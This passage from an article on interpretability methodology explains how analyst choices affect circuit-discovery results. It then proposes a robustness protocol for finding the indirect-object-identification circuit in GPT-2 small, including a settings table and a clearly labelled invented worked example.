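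Mahale asks analysts to list the defensible options with a citation for each, publish the code that turns a circuit into a claim, and run every combination. Reporting discarded runs matters because the discard rate can differ greatly between options. In his grid, it was 0.3% for comprehensiveness and 77.9% for sufficiency, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. Standardising one setting is seldom enough. Fixing the ablation reduced the flip rate only from 73.2% to 70.1%, and fixing the corruption reduced it only to 70.9%.

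A weakness of this protocol is that the analyst draws up the list of options. Agreement is easier to reach when the list is short, so someone else should be able to add to it. The protocol also doesn't establish which setting is right, even though changing some settings, such as the ablation, can change the question. A sensible compromise is to fix the settings that define the question and vary those that shouldn't change the answer.

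### A protocol for one IOI run

This protocol applies that compromise to GPT-2 small. The researcher fixes the following before the search.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Which edges make the model prefer the right name to the repeated one? |
| Prompts | 1,000 for discovery, 500 for choosing the size and 1,000 for the final test, from 15 templates with both name orders equally common |
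| Corruption | A third name in place of the second mention of the repeated one |
| Metric | Logit difference |
| Ablation | Noising of edges at all token positions, with values from the corrupted prompt |
| Scoring | EAP-IG with five points, averaged over prompts |
| Selection | Greedy search by absolute score, then removal of parts with no inputs or no outputs |
| Size | The smallest circuit with a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.15 |

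To choose a circuit size, the researcher can try the range that Hanna and colleagues use, which goes from 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then from 200 to 1,000 in steps of 100. The researcher then keeps that size in later runs, unless they are testing size itself, so that differences in size don't lower the overlap between circuits.

The researcher then varies the rest:

1. **Prompts.** Draw 100 bootstrap samples, keeping the mix of templates and name orders constant. Record how often each edge appears and the distribution of overlaps. The scores of 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts take up about 130 megabytes, so the software can save them and average them again without rerunning the model.
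2. **Estimation.** Repeat the search with CEAP and with more integration points, then with half and twice as many edges.
3. **Name order.** Find separate circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts and test each on the other order.
4. **Alternatives.** Search again with a penalty on edges already used, and put any new circuit through the same tests.
5. **Controls.** Score an empty circuit, random circuits of the same size, and circuits found by the same method in a model with scrambled weights.

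ABC prompts and mean ablation are also worth trying, but their results belong under separate headings because both methods change the question being tested. The final test results should include the average faithfulness, the average absolute gap between circuit and model, and the prompts on which the circuit does worst.

In an invented example, the chosen circuit has 200 edges and a faithfulness of 0.88 on the test prompts. The mean bootstrap overlap is 0.69, and the distribution of overlaps has a single peak. Of the 200 edges, 150 appear in at least 90% of the bootstrap samples, and these 150 alone have a faithfulness of 0.81. The mean overlap is below the tentative threshold of 0.8, but the researcher can still claim that, with third-name corruption and resample ablation, these 150 edges recur in at least 90% of bootstrap samples and recover 81% of the model's average effect on new prompts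 from the same templates.

The other 50 edges belong in an appendix with their frequencies. If the ABBA and BABA circuits fail on each other's prompts, the researcher should report two circuits, even if the pooled one scores well. If the penalised search finds another circuit that passes the same tests, the researcher should claim only to have found "a circuit" for IOI and publish both edge lists.
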